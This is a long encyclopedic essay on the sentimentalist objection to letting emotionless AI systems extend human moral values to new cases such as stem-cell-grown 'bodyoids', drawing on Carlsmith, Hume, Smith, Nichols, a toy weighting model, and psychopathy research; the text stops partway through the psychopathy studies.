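# The sentimentalist objection to letting machines extend human moral values

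## The objection, stated as an argument

The sentimentalist objection is an argument against relying on artificial intelligence to decide what human values imply in situations nobody has yet faced. It starts from sentimentalism, a family of views in moral philosophy, with modern roots in eighteenth-century Britain, according to which emotions and desires play the leading role in moral judgment. Its proponents conclude that a machine without emotions and desires, however well it reasons, would extend human values in ways that people would not. The objection matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because people may well want AI systems to help adapt their moral ideas to a much-changed world.

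A recent medical proposal is a test case. *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) discusses "bodyoids", animal or human bodies that scientists would grow from stem cells and that could never be conscious or perceive anything. Human bodyoids could supply organs for transplant and allow research that risks no pain. Nobody can make one yet, as The Free Press' critical essay *Scientists Want to Make Real-Life Zombies* (2025) points out. The proposers call the ethical concerns substantial and, according to NewsNation's *Spare bodies will solve medical challenges*, accept that the idea may disturb some people.

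Suppose a reasoner that has never felt anything has learned from people that they must not hurt one another or use one another without consent. It finds no pain in the human bodyoid and no will that someone could override. Since donated organs are chronically scarce, it might conclude that people may grow human bodyoids, or even that they ought to. Some people would agree. Others would recoil from keeping a living human body as stock, and would take their reaction as a sign that they had never valued human bodies only for the mind inside. The reasoner can record that many people recoil, but it is much less clear whether it would give that reaction the weight people give it. People themselves may not know what weight that is until they have lived with the practice for a while.

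### Carrying a value to a new case

Moral extrapolation means working out what a set of values implies for cases beyond those in which people formed them. In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares this to a problem in machine learning. A model learns from a limited range of training data, but its developers need it to behave well on inputs outside that range. Human intuitions and practices are like training data in that they settle how a concept such as honesty applies to familiar cases. The less familiar the case, the less sure people are how the concept applies, or even what would count as applying it consistently.

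Philosophers can extend moral values by proposing a principle, such as that the right act is the one that produces the most net pleasure, and testing it on odd cases. One is the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway tram, but only if another person dies. If the principle gives a repellent answer, they may change the principle or give up the intuition that the answer is wrong. They weigh their intuitions against the simplicity and appeal of the principle. After enough adjustments to both, their principles and judgments about cases fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. The process can overturn a practice as well as extend one. For example, a person who thought it acceptable to eat meat may decide that it is wrong. Two philosophers may also reach different conclusions, since they can reconcile the same intuitions in different ways.

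The objection depends on a consequence that Carlsmith draws from this. He suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to a question such as whether people may use pigs in medical experiments, and that different ways of refining a single value system may give different verdicts. People may still care that the extension goes their way, because it is theirs, even if they have no clear idea what their way is. He therefore writes of "human-like" rather than correct philosophy, and he thinks that teaching it to a machine may be closer to acculturation than to teaching mathematics. He also grants that different humans might extend their values differently, so "our way" always means the way of some person or group.

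Carlsmith's most serious example is manipulation. A superintelligent system that could predict how people would respond to anything it told them would face dilemmas that no parent, teacher or advertiser has faced. It could not always ask humans for guidance, because the situation might be too complicated for them to follow, there might be no time, or the wording of the question might determine the answer. Carlsmith traces the way humans handle such matters to contingent features of human psychology, and a sentimentalist would say that the most important of these is feeling.

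### Four sentimentalist theses and their rival

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces the view with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A handyman spends a whole day installing a skylight in a neighbor's roof, work worth more than 600 euros, and asks for nothing. Some days later the neighbor mentions a diving course that costs about 150 euros and says how much fun it would be to go together. The handyman says he would love to go but does not have the money. The neighbor goes alone. Most readers feel something negative towards the neighbor and also think he acted wrongly. Sentimentalists hold that the feeling drives the thought, but they mean four different claims by this.

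| Thesis | Claim about the neighbor's wrong | Views it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | Sentiments fundamentally explain why people think he acted wrongly | Possibly rationalism, and intuitionism, on which people grasp basic moral truths by intellectual insight |
| Judgment | The thought that he acted wrongly consists at least partly of a sentiment, or is a belief about sentiments | In some versions, cognitivism, on which moral judgments are beliefs |
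| Metaphysical | The wrongness itself has to do with people's sentimental responses | Realism about mind-independent moral facts; error theory, on which moral claims are all false |
| Epistemic | Suitable sentiments have a central place in justifying or understanding the verdict | Rationalism and intuitionism |

"Sentiment" is a wide term here. It includes emotions, feelings, desires and even plans, along with dispositions to have them.

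The four theses are logically independent. The philosopher Sabine Roeser, for example, holds that we grasp moral facts directly through moral emotions, but that these facts are not part of the natural world and do not come from the emotions. So she accepts the epistemic thesis and rejects the metaphysical one. This independence matters because the objection relies on different theses at different points. The explanatory thesis is enough to argue that a machine without feelings would judge differently from people. Arguing that the machine would then be wrong also requires a claim about what moral facts are or how anyone can know them.

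Rationalism, whose best-known defender is Immanuel Kant, is the view that reasoning alone can yield moral judgment or moral knowledge. If moral truths are like theorems, a being without feelings could in principle reach them, and might do so more reliably because it has none. Kant's version rests on practical reason, the reasoning by which an agent decides what to do, so it requires a being with a will, but not one that feels compassion.

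David Hume (1711–1776) held that reason alone can neither move people in the way morality does nor tell them what is right. He thought moral approval comes from a special kind of pleasure in considering a person's character without regard to one's own interests. Adam Smith (1723–1790) thought it comes from imagining oneself in another's place and finding that one's own feelings match the other's. Both thought raw feeling needs correction, Hume from a point of view that people can share and Smith by the reactions of an imagined impartial spectator. Hume also thought that people often need to do a good deal of reasoning, to draw distinctions and establish the facts, before they can judge by sentiment. A defender of the objection can therefore accept that reasoning plays a part in moral thought, however large, as long as the final judgment rests on feeling.

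### The six steps

In the argument below, a felt response is a sentiment that a judge has towards the case, rather than a description or prediction of one.

1. Human moral verdicts depend on felt responses.
2. New cases need fresh verdicts, and not only inference from old ones.
3. The machine lacks felt responses.
4. Nothing else that the machine has would yield the same verdicts.
5. So the machine's extension of human values diverges from the extension that people would give.
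6. The divergence is a departure from human values and not a correction of them, so people should not endorse the machine's conclusions in advance.

To endorse conclusions in advance is to accept the results of a reasoning process before knowing them, out of trust in the process.

The objection depends on step 2 more than it seems to, because it works only if feelings are needed again each time people apply a value to a new kind of case. If feelings produced human values long ago and are no longer needed, a machine could take over the finished values and apply them. The divergence in step 5 can be narrow. It would be enough for the argument if a machine agreed with people about theft and broken promises and disagreed with them only about bodyoids or manipulation. A narrow divergence would also be harder to detect, since the machine's good record on familiar cases would encourage people to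 trust it on the others.

### Who denies which step

The philosopher Joshua May denies that human verdicts depend on felt responses in the way step 1 requires. In 2018 work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that experiments with incidental emotions, such as disgust from a foul smell unrelated to the act being judged, have found only minor effects on moral verdicts. He holds that people typically reach their verdicts by reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious, from features such as whether an agent meant the harm. A fair reply in the encyclopedia entry is that the best evidence for sentimentalism is a different finding, that people condemn the sorts of things that ordinarily make them angry or upset, which a sentimentalist can explain but a rationalist has to put down to coincidence. This reply does not refute May's account of unconscious reasoning, though,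 and a machine might be able to copy reasoning of that kind.

Some sentimentalists dispute step 2. Shaun Nichols holds that people regard a rule as moral rather than conventional when it forbids something to which they already have a negative emotional reaction. Once the rule is in place, a person can apply it without feeling anything at the time. Smith had similarly observed that most moral judgments come from general rules which people first drew from their emotional responses to particular cases. If judgment works that way, a machine could adopt the rules. But a rule against harming human beings does not settle whether a bodyoid is a human being in the relevant sense, and someone or something has to decide that.

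The psychologist Joshua Greene challenges the same step more directly. In Edge's *A New Science of Morality, Part 2*, he likens the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings, which deliver quick likes and dislikes, are efficient and usually work well. The manual mode is slow and easy to get wrong, but it "allows you to tackle new kinds of problems." On this view, the sentimentalist has it backwards, because people should rely least on feeling in new cases. Greene's comparison shows that reasoning is more flexible than gut reaction, but it doesn't show where reasoning gets its aims, just as a camera's manual mode doesn't determine which picture the photographer wants.

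Researchers who try to build emotion into machines reject step 3, at least as a permanent truth. Step 4 has the most varied opposition. Rationalists reject it because they think reasoning can supply the verdicts, and others because they think a model can learn the pattern of human verdicts from human writing. Carlsmith in effect rejects it too, because he expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of human-like philosophy by default and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

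A person can grant every earlier step and still reject step 6. A realist who believes that moral facts don't depend on anyone's feelings can say that where the machine differs from people, it may have seen something they missed. The Stoics would have gone further and considered a judge without ordinary grief, anger and love an improvement, since they held that these states involve false judgments about what is good and bad. Carlsmith rejects the practical conclusion because a machine that has a slightly inhuman idea of honesty, and extends it in a slightly inhuman way, might still be honest enough in the cases that matter.

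### An early statement of the worry

A user with the pseudonym lump1 posted a version of the objection in an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. Katja Grace ran the group on the forum LessWrong. The comment was part of the twenty-fifth session, on the components a designer would have to choose when giving a machine values, and it also appears in *All of lump1's Comments + Replies*. The session opened on 3 March 2015, according to the index in LessWrong's *Reading Group*.

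The commenter lump1 places moral sentiments at the root of ethics and finds it hard to imagine an intelligent being that reasons morally without feeling any. Researchers, lump1 expects, will probably not go out of their way to give machines anger, empathy, shame or disgust, and will assume that a set of preference values over outcomes is all the ethics a machine needs. In that case, lump1 would rather the machine did not deliberate about values at all, but concedes that such deliberation might be hard to prevent in a superintelligence. Humans are fairly predictable and mostly not monstrous, lump1 argues, because a human moral psychology grounds their decisions. A machine without that grounding might go wrong in ways people can hardly imagine, so lump1 wants "an artificial, superintelligent Hume."

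In the comment, lump1 claims that moral judgment depends on feeling and that the machine has none, and fears that its verdicts will diverge from human ones. There is no argument that new cases need fresh feelings, or that nothing else could replace them. The commenter also admits that many human moral emotions make it harder to do the right thing, and says a designer should strengthen sympathy, philanthropy and the urge for fairness relative to the rest. This is hard to reconcile with step 6, because it implies that human feelings as they are do not set the standard and that some departures from human verdicts would be improvements. The commenter does not explain how a designer would know which ones.

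In an answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used Hume for a different argument, that intelligence does not determine preferences. For any mind that prefers one outcome to another, one can describe a mind with a slightly different algorithm and the opposite preference. People who want a machine to do its own moral reasoning must therefore supply the framework for it. Yudkowsky's remedy, a well-chosen utility function (a formal ranking of outcomes), is very close to what lump1 thought inadequate.

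### Three ways to lack sentiments

The two writers differ partly over what a machine without sentiments would lack. It might have no feelings, nothing that plays the role of emotion, or no motivation, and it could lack one of these and still have another.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems without sentience, the capacity to feel, could in principle have what the political philosopher John Rawls called the two moral powers, which are a sense of justice and a conception of the good. The paper is about whether such systems could count as persons, but its argument also bears on step 3, because it implies that a system could have a sense of justice without having any feelings about injustice.

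In a person, compassion directs attention, changes how much weight a consideration gets and prepares the body to act. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of theories about emotion in AI, gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of a system with no emotional mechanisms, and reports the view that adding them could introduce human-like irrationality. Functional emotion, by contrast, is an internal pattern in a model that influences its behavior as an emotion would influence a person's. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

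AlphaGo also shows why motivation needs to be treated separately from emotion. It has no emotional mechanisms, yet it selects its moves in order to win. A program that only predicted which acts people would condemn, with no tendency to avoid those acts, would not be guided by a goal even in this sense. Many sentimentalists believe that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least somewhat inclined against it. On their view, the program would not be making moral judgments, even if its predictions were perfectly accurate.

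Which lack matters depends on the kind of sentimentalism behind step 1. In the 1930s, A. J. Ayer identified moral judgment with a special ethical feeling. Later philosophers in his tradition could find no single feeling common to all moral thoughts, so they turned to the role that moral attitudes play in a person's psychology. For Simon Blackburn, to disapprove of pollution is to be averse to it, to dislike other people's indifference to it, and to prefer not to become indifferent oneself. That description doesn't mention what disapproval feels like, so a machine that felt nothing might satisfy it. Philosophers who compare emotion with perception require more. Adam Pelser argues that someone incapable of awe can learn from others that a thing is sublime, much as a color-blind person can learn that a thing is red, but has no direct access to its sublimity. Learning from others may be enough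 in familiar cases, but in a new case there is no one to learn from because nobody has yet had the experience.

The objection can look stronger than it is if its terms shift between these senses. Many readers will grant step 3 because they suppose that machines feel nothing. But if a system felt nothing and still had internal states that affected its judgment exactly as compassion and disgust affect a person's, it would reach the same verdicts as a person, and step 4 would be false. A defender of the objection has to reply either that such states can't exist without feeling or that the machines in question lack the states too. Researchers can test the second reply, because it is a claim about how particular systems work.

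## How a felt response can decide the way a value is extended

A member of a hospital ethics committee has to decide whether the hospital may keep human bodyoids, which are bodies grown without minds, as a source of organs. She has firm views about consent, pain and respect for the dead, but she formed them before anyone proposed growing such bodies. Her feelings could affect the decision at four points: when she notices what matters about the case, when she weighs those things, when she reaches a verdict, and when she recoils from what a principle would commit her to. A machine without feelings would lack something different at each point, and some of these gaps look easier to fill than others.

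### From noticing to recoil

The proposal mentions stem cells, organ shortages and the absence of consciousness, but not that someone would have to tend the bodies every day. She may think of this because she pictures the ward and something in the picture bothers her. People expect a moral judge to use imagination this way. The philosopher Roderick Firth, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thought that people disqualify the verdict of anyone who has failed to imagine vividly what a thing would be like. A machine could replace much of this imagining with a list of the ward's features, probably including more than she would think of. But a list of two hundred features is little help until somebody picks out the dozen that matter.

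She has to weigh the lives of patients who will die without a transplant against the use of a living human body as a store of organs, and there is no common unit for comparing them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that quick feelings cause most moral judgments, and that evolution prepared people to respond to suffering with compassion, cheating with anger and impurity with disgust. If he is right, the weight she gives each side depends partly on how much she pities the patients and how much the ward disgusts her.

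Feelings influence both the objections to bodyoids and the case for them. Joshua Greene has argued that gut reactions drive judgments such as the view that killing one person to save five is wrong, while utilitarian judgments, which are based on total welfare, come from conscious reasoning. Guy Kahane replied that the broader data show a divide between intuitive and counterintuitive judgments, whichever moral theory they favor. A machine without feelings should therefore not be expected to drop the objections to bodyoids and keep the case for them, since it would also lack compassion for the patients and would need some other ground for counting their deaths.

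People can strongly dislike something without thinking it wrong, and the encyclopedia entry criticizes Haidt for not explaining the difference. Allan Gibbard explains it by saying that to think an act wrong is to think it makes sense to feel guilty for doing it and to resent others who do it. The committee member may know everything about what the bodies are, who benefits and who is upset, and still not have decided whether resentment makes sense. Gibbard treats that decision as accepting a norm, which means tending to act and feel in certain ways rather than believing something about the world. A machine could learn all the same facts and have nothing that corresponds to accepting a norm.

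Feeling can also influence her after she reaches a verdict, when she tries to turn that verdict into a principle. Suppose she concludes that anyone may use a human body for a good purpose if no mind has ever depended on it. This permits using bodyoids as organ donors, but it also permits a company to grow them for cheap meat. She finds that revolting and restricts the principle to medicine. Someone who felt no revulsion would have kept the broader principle, and the two of them would then disagree about later proposals, such as using bodyoids in crash tests. Her revulsion at one use has therefore changed how she extends the value to other uses she had not considered.

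Whether a machine could do without this reaction depends on what causes it. Haidt reports that people condemn harmless incest between siblings and then can't give a reason, which he takes as a sign that people mostly come up with reasons for their moral views afterwards. Daniel Jacobson thinks the evidence for this is very thin. Peter Railton points out that such incest carries a real risk of emotional damage, so people may be responding to a reason they can't immediately put into words. If the reaction usually tracks such reasons, a machine could find them by thinking about the case. If there is no reason behind the reaction, the machine would have to share it or predict it.

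### Hume's sympathy and its correction

David Hume used the word "sympathy" for sharing what another person feels, which people would now call empathy. In his account, it works by association. An observer who sees the effect of a passion, such as tears, or its cause, such as an injury, thinks of the passion itself, and that thought turns into the same passion in her. Because she shares other people's pleasures and pains in this way, character traits that reliably please others give her the special pleasure behind moral approval.

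Surprisingly, sympathy alone would probably lead the committee member to approve of those who run the bodyoid ward, unless the ward upsets a great many people. She can share the patients' relief and any distress the ward causes nurses or relatives, but she can't share any feeling with the bodyoid, because it feels nothing.

Sympathy needs correcting in two respects. It favors people who are close to us or like us, although we can approve of the virtues of strangers and even of enemies. It also responds to results, although we don't think less of an honest and generous person because prison prevents her from helping anyone, a case Hume called "virtue in rags." We correct for both distortions by judging from a common point of view. We set aside our own interests, our present mood and our relation to the person, and consider how her character affects those around her. Without this correction,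 we would keep contradicting one another. Someone who calls a man vicious expects listeners to agree, and they won't if she is only reporting how he strikes her today.

A machine could do much of this correction, because once a reaction exists, discounting it for distance or mood is a matter of calculation. But Hume's account offers no standard that people could consult in place of their reactions, since the common point of view is itself a way of having them. That point of view also depends on people having compared their reactions. They have done so about honesty and generosity for a very long time but have hardly begun to do so about bodyoids, so in a new case even the correction is unfinished.

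Sophie de Grouchy, who published an account of sympathy in 1798, added that the process relies on memory. She thought privileged people who had not been through the "school of pain and adversity" would lack compassion. Her point was political, but it also poses a problem for anyone who hopes to build a Humean machine. A system that had never suffered could get from someone's tears to the idea of grief but have no grief of its own to recall.

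### Smith's change of places

In Adam Smith's account, a person judges someone else by imagining herself in their place, which philosophers now call simulation. Her approval is the pleasure of finding that what she feels there roughly matches what she takes the other person to feel. Smith thought that people assess beliefs, jokes and business decisions in the same way, but that praising or blaming an action takes more than this one comparison. For blame, she asks whether she can share the resentment of those the act affected and whether she can share the motives of the person who did it.

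The bodyoid is a difficult case for this account too. The committee member may well feel horror if she imagines lying in the ward. But the bodyoid feels nothing, so it has no horror or resentment for her to share. She can easily share the gratitude of a patient with a new kidney, and the surgeon's motives are decent. On a literal reading of Smith, she would therefore approve. Michael Slote's recent theory, on which approval is a warmth that we catch from an agent's own warmth towards others, supports the same conclusion, because the surgeon cares about the patients. Jesse Prinz has objected to Slote that failing to share someone's warmth is not disapproval and does not motivate people as disapproval does.

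Empathy and disgust can lead to different judgments about bodyoids, though supporters of the objection to machines often speak of them together, as if a machine that lacked both would go wrong in one direction. Empathy explains why people care about the patients, but it does much less to explain why they would recoil from the ward. A sentimentalist who wants to defend the recoil has to appeal to disgust, or to some feeling about human bodies that doesn't depend on whether the bodies are conscious. A machine with a perfect substitute for empathy but none for disgust might endorse bodyoids more readily than people would.

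Smith's mechanism also shows most clearly what a machine without feelings would have to replace. A judge who imagines herself in another person's position doesn't need a theory of how people react, because she can use her own reactions. A judge with no reactions of her own would have to predict how much aversion a person in that position would feel. The prediction might be very good, but it would still differ in kind from a reaction, and it could go wrong in ways that a person who simply reacted could not.

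But the committee member's own reactions aren't fixed either. Smith held that people want others to share their feelings, so they moderate those feelings to a level that an informed and impartial spectator could go along with. Antti Kauppinen describes this in modern terms as emotion regulation, in which people shift their attention and reconsider what a situation means. After a year of successful transplants, the committee member might look at the ward and think first of the patients who went home. The practice would then have changed the disgust she was supposed to judge it by.

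### Nichols's stored rules

Hume and Smith both describe a judge who feels something about the case, but much moral judgment involves no such feeling. Someone who reads that a bookkeeper stole from her employer can say at once that it was wrong, without feeling angry. Shaun Nichols built his theory to allow for this. *Norms with feeling* (Nichols, 2002) divides the capacity for moral judgment into a body of information about which actions are prohibited and an affective mechanism, meaning one that produces emotional reactions, such as distress at the suffering of others.

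The information by itself would give a person rules of every sort, from "do not hit" to "do not wear a hat indoors." People treat the rules backed by emotional reactions as moral, so they judge that hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. They treat the rest as conventions that the relevant authority could change. If the theory is right, people should also treat some rules that have nothing to do with harm as more than conventions, as long as breaking them causes a strong emotional reaction. Nichols tested this with disgusting acts such as spitting at the table, and found that people distinguished them from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways that they distinguish moral violations.

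Nichols, like Grouchy before him, holds that a person can apply a stored rule without feeling anything. Grouchy wrote that people obey general moral sentiments without thinking back to how they first formed them. This weakens the argument against machines considerably, because its second step, that each new case needs a fresh verdict, fails for every case that a stored rule plainly covers. Such rules would cover many cases that look new. For example, judging that it is wrong to steal from an online account takes no more feeling than judging that it is wrong to steal from a purse.

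Bodyoids are different, because it isn't clear which rule covers them. On Nichols's theory, feeling still affects whether people treat a rule about them as moral. Suppose a health ministry bans the keeping of bodyoids. If the practice revolts people, they will come to see the ban as moral and would go on condemning the practice after the ministry lifted it. Otherwise, they will see the ban as an ordinary regulation. People would find out which kind of rule the ban would become through their own reactions. A machine that had the list of prohibitions but no affective mechanism could learn that the ban exists, but might not be able to tell which kind of rule it would become.

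Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, disputes Nichols's use of evidence from psychopaths and, among other objections, raises two about the mechanism itself. Nichols treats emotional reactions as fast and involuntary, but Fu points out that the thought that one plus one makes two is also fast and involuntary. A quick response to a new case may therefore be the unconscious reasoning that Joshua May describes. Fu's second objection uses the 2018 Champions League final, in which the Real Madrid defender Sergio Ramos fouled Liverpool's Mohamed Salah, who was injured and had to leave the match. Fu, a Liverpool supporter, was angry about the foul and upset about the injury, and had a rule against harming people, but did not judge that Ramos had acted immorally. If so, a person can have both a rule against an act and a strong emotion about it without judging it immoral.

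Nichols could answer the football case by saying that the ordinary rule against harming people does not apply between players who have agreed to physical contact. But then something other than emotion has to settle where the rule applies, which is the difficult question in a new case. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, goes further and finds no compelling evidence that emotions are either necessary or sufficient for moral judgment. Eggers is arguing against philosophers who hold that moral judgments consist of emotions. The argument against machines could still hold, since it requires only that feelings influence verdicts in the cases that stored rules leave open.

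### Which of Erasmus's rules survived

Nichols also has historical evidence that feelings push norms in a particular direction over time. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), he argues that societies come up with all sorts of rules, and that those that fit people's emotional dispositions tend to spread and last through cultural evolution. This would explain why nearly every society forbids harming the innocent, even if no one is born with the rule. He tested the idea using a book of manners.

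The book was *On Good Manners for Boys*, which the Dutch humanist Erasmus wrote in the sixteenth century. Nichols took the rules from several representative sections and gave them to two groups of independent coders. One group used a checklist to decide whether the conduct each rule forbade could cause "core disgust", the part of disgust that many psychologists think varies little across cultures. The other group said whether the rule still belonged to the etiquette they knew. *When does psychology drive culture?* (Morin, 2011) reports that most of the rules against disgusting conduct had lasted, while most of the others had not. Nichols's paper, *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), concludes that the disgust rules were much more likely to survive.

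His explanation is based on memory. People more easily recall information that arouses a strong emotion, especially after a long time, and they are more likely to enforce the rules they remember and teach them to their children. Over enough generations, the rules against disgusting acts are the ones that remain, without anyone having to decide that these acts are worse than other breaches of etiquette.

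The sociologist Norbert Elias, whose history of manners suggested the study, had explained the same trend differently. He thought that the threshold of repugnance had moved, so that people came to be disgusted by things that had not disgusted their ancestors. Nichols holds that the threshold stayed where it was and the rules moved towards it. If Nichols is right, a machine could roughly predict where people's norms are heading from what disgusts them today. If Elias is right, what disgusts people will have changed by the time their norms do, and a forecast based on present feelings would go wrong even if it described those feelings perfectly.

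Spitting shows how hard it is to choose between them. Wouters recounts in *Manners* that Erasmus told his readers to spit under the table, not on it or over it. Later generations restricted spitting more and more and finally banned it, and in the West even the urge to spit has mostly gone. A coder could reasonably say that Erasmus's rule survives, since people still may not spit on the table, or that it has disappeared, since everyone now forbids what he allowed. If the urge itself has gone, people's feelings have probably changed as well as their rules. Digital History's *Private Life* is closer to Elias's view, describing the world of Erasmus as one in which people expressed emotion more directly and with fewer inhibitions.

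A related weakness of the design is that the people who judged what was disgusting grew up with modern manners. A checklist limits how far their upbringing could affect their answers, but some acts may still strike them as disgusting because the rule against them survived. In that case the rule would have caused the feeling. The study also covers only one book, one emotion and one part of the world, and etiquette is not the same as morality. *Metapsychology*'s review of Nichols's book *Sentimental Rules* judges his account of how norms develop less successful than his account of moral judgment.

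Morin cautions that if Nichols had run the study a few years after the book came out, he might have found no effect of disgust, because the author's fame would have masked it. The book went through 130 editions. Morin suggests more generally that widely shared feelings shape a tradition most when it passes along a chain of many people who each reach only a few others, as children's games do. A few people who can address a multitude, with schools and books to help, can sustain a doctrine that has little natural appeal, as Christian missionaries did with the Trinity in the Solomon Islands.

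By the same reasoning, feelings would have less influence on new norms if most people took their moral guidance from a handful of AI systems, each advising millions. If a system's verdict on bodyoids did not fit how people felt, it might still last, because the slow selection Nichols describes would have little chance to remove it. So the study moderately supports the idea that emotion influences how norms change over centuries, but gives rather little reason to think emotion would correct a machine's mistakes in time.

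### A toy model

A small calculation can show how a difference in the role of feeling might remain hidden until a new case comes along. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a theory of how anyone judges. Suppose that a reasoner rates the wrongness of an act, W, on a scale from 0 to 10, using two inputs. One is felt aversion, h. The other is counted harm, n, which is what one would get by adding up the damage to everyone affected. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the share that aversion has in the verdict:

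W = a·h + (1 − a)·n

Psychologists have defended theories near both ends of this range. *An Affective Harm Account of Moral Judgment* tries to reconcile early theories, which hold that people condemn an act more strongly the more harmful they judge it to be, with later ones, which hold that they condemn it more strongly the more negative feeling they have about it. In the model, the early theories have a weight near 0 and the later ones a weight near 1.

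Suppose that in familiar cases people's aversion has come to match the harm, so that h = n. The formula then becomes W = a·h + (1 − a)·h, which equals h whatever the weight a is. A reasoner that goes almost entirely by feeling and one that goes almost entirely by counting will therefore give identical verdicts on every familiar case, and no number of such cases will distinguish them.

Now take a case in which h and n differ, and two reasoners with weights a and a′. Subtracting one verdict from the other gives the size of their disagreement:

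W − W′ = (a − a′)(h − n)

The two reasoners' disagreement grows with the difference between their weights and with the distance between aversion and harm. If either is zero, they agree. Suppose the first reasoner has a weight of 0.8, as a person might, and the second has a weight of 0.1.

| Case | Aversion h | Harm n | Verdict with a = 0.8 | Verdict with a′ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary theft | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
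| A product that slightly shortens the lives of millions of strangers | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Keeping human bodyoids for organs | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2.6 |

The second row describes a harm that is large in total but spread too thinly to upset anyone much. The first reasoner rates it a minor wrong and the second a serious one, a gap of 4.2 points. The gap is the same size for the bodyoids, but there the first reasoner gives the more serious rating. Someone who had compared the two reasoners on a thousand thefts would not have expected either result.

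In the model, one case off the familiar line is enough to determine the weight a. If a reasoner gives 3.2 when h is 2 and n is 8, then a must be 0.8. This suggests testing the machine on cases where feeling and harm differ, and comparing its verdicts with people's. The test works only where people already have a settled verdict. Small departures from the line don't help much. If aversion and harm differ by 0.1 in a familiar case, these two reasoners' verdicts differ by only 0.07, which would be lost among ordinary disagreements between people.

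So far the second reasoner has had the wrong weight. A machine could have the right weight and still go wrong, because it has no felt aversion to put into the formula. It has to use a predicted aversion, p, which it might get from what people have written. Its verdict is then a·p + (1 − a)·n, and its error is the difference between this and the human verdict:

error = a(p − h)

In the earlier example of the thinly spread harm, the weight is 0.8 and the true aversion is 2. If the machine predicts an aversion of 5, its verdict is 5.6 instead of 3.2, an error of 2.4. The same bad prediction would shift the verdict of a reasoner with a weight of 0.1 by only 0.3. The more closely a machine copies the human reliance on feeling, the more it depends on predicting the feeling correctly. Getting the weight right does not prevent this error, and in a new case there may be nothing to check the prediction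 against until people have reacted.

The model treats aversion and harm as separate, though people may notice a harm only because something about it upset them. It leaves out the recoil that makes someone rewrite a principle, and Gibbard's idea that a verdict is partly a decision about how to feel. It also holds the weight constant, though a person might rely on feeling in questions about bodies and on counting in questions about money. These simplifications don't affect the main result, which needs only two inputs that agree in familiar cases and may differ in others. Agreement between a machine and people on familiar cases does not show that they would agree on new ones.

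The arithmetic doesn't make one verdict better than another, and "error" here means only distance from what people would conclude. The committee member may have a low aversion to the thinly spread harm only because the victims are strangers. Hume would tell her to correct for that, which would move her from 3.2 towards 7.4, the machine's verdict. Her high aversion to the ward might be a similar prejudice, or it might be a response to something about human bodies that a count of harms leaves out. If it is such a response, 2.6 is the verdict that needs correcting.

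## What happens to human moral judgment when an emotion is missing or added

The first step of the objection claims that human moral verdicts depend on felt responses. If so, people who feel less than others should judge differently from them, and so should volunteers in whom an experimenter has just aroused an extra emotion. Psychologists have tested both predictions by studying people with psychopathy, brain injuries, autism or an inability to feel pain, and by exposing volunteers to foul smells and bitter drinks before asking for moral verdicts. The results support a narrower claim. Missing emotion makes the clearest difference where ordinary moral rules conflict, and emotion from an unrelated source makes little difference in any kind of case.

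### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by a lack of empathy and guilt, superficial charm, dishonesty and poor impulse control. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether people with the disorder can tell moral rules from conventional ones, using a task that the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel had designed for children. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, the experimenter describes a transgression, such as hitting another child or wearing pajamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, or if it happened in another place or time. Most children treat the two kinds of transgression differently by age four.

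Blair's participants were patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having Psychopathic Disorder, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*. He compared ten who met the clinical criteria for psychopathy with ten who did not. The psychopathic patients failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They tended to deny that any of the acts would be acceptable, whoever allowed it (Levy 2014, *Psychopaths and blame*). This doesn't fit the usual explanation, that people who don't empathize with victims can't see suffering as a reason that holds regardless of authority. Someone with that problem should have said that a teacher may permit hitting, but these patients tended to say that a teacher may not even permit talking in class. Patients who hope for release also have a motive to condemn every act.

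Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore made participants sort transgressions into moral and conventional ones, a format meant to limit strategic answers of this kind. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did, but some components of psychopathy did, as did unrelated variables such as IQ. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

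A person could do well on Aharoni's forced-choice task by knowing how other people classify the acts, without sharing their view. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that tried to separate knowing a moral view from sharing it. Some American online workers said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others partly in their own standards and partly in their understanding of society's. The distinction matters for machines because a system that only predicted what people condemn might pass Aharoni's task easily.

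Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled the results of 27 samples with 4,376 participants. They left out Turiel's task and looked at sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, and at tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In the Kohlberg tests, participants typically rank the reasons that bear on a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. They counted two things as signs of atypical judgment, readily sacrificing one person to save several and giving more weight to personal interest and less to universal principles.

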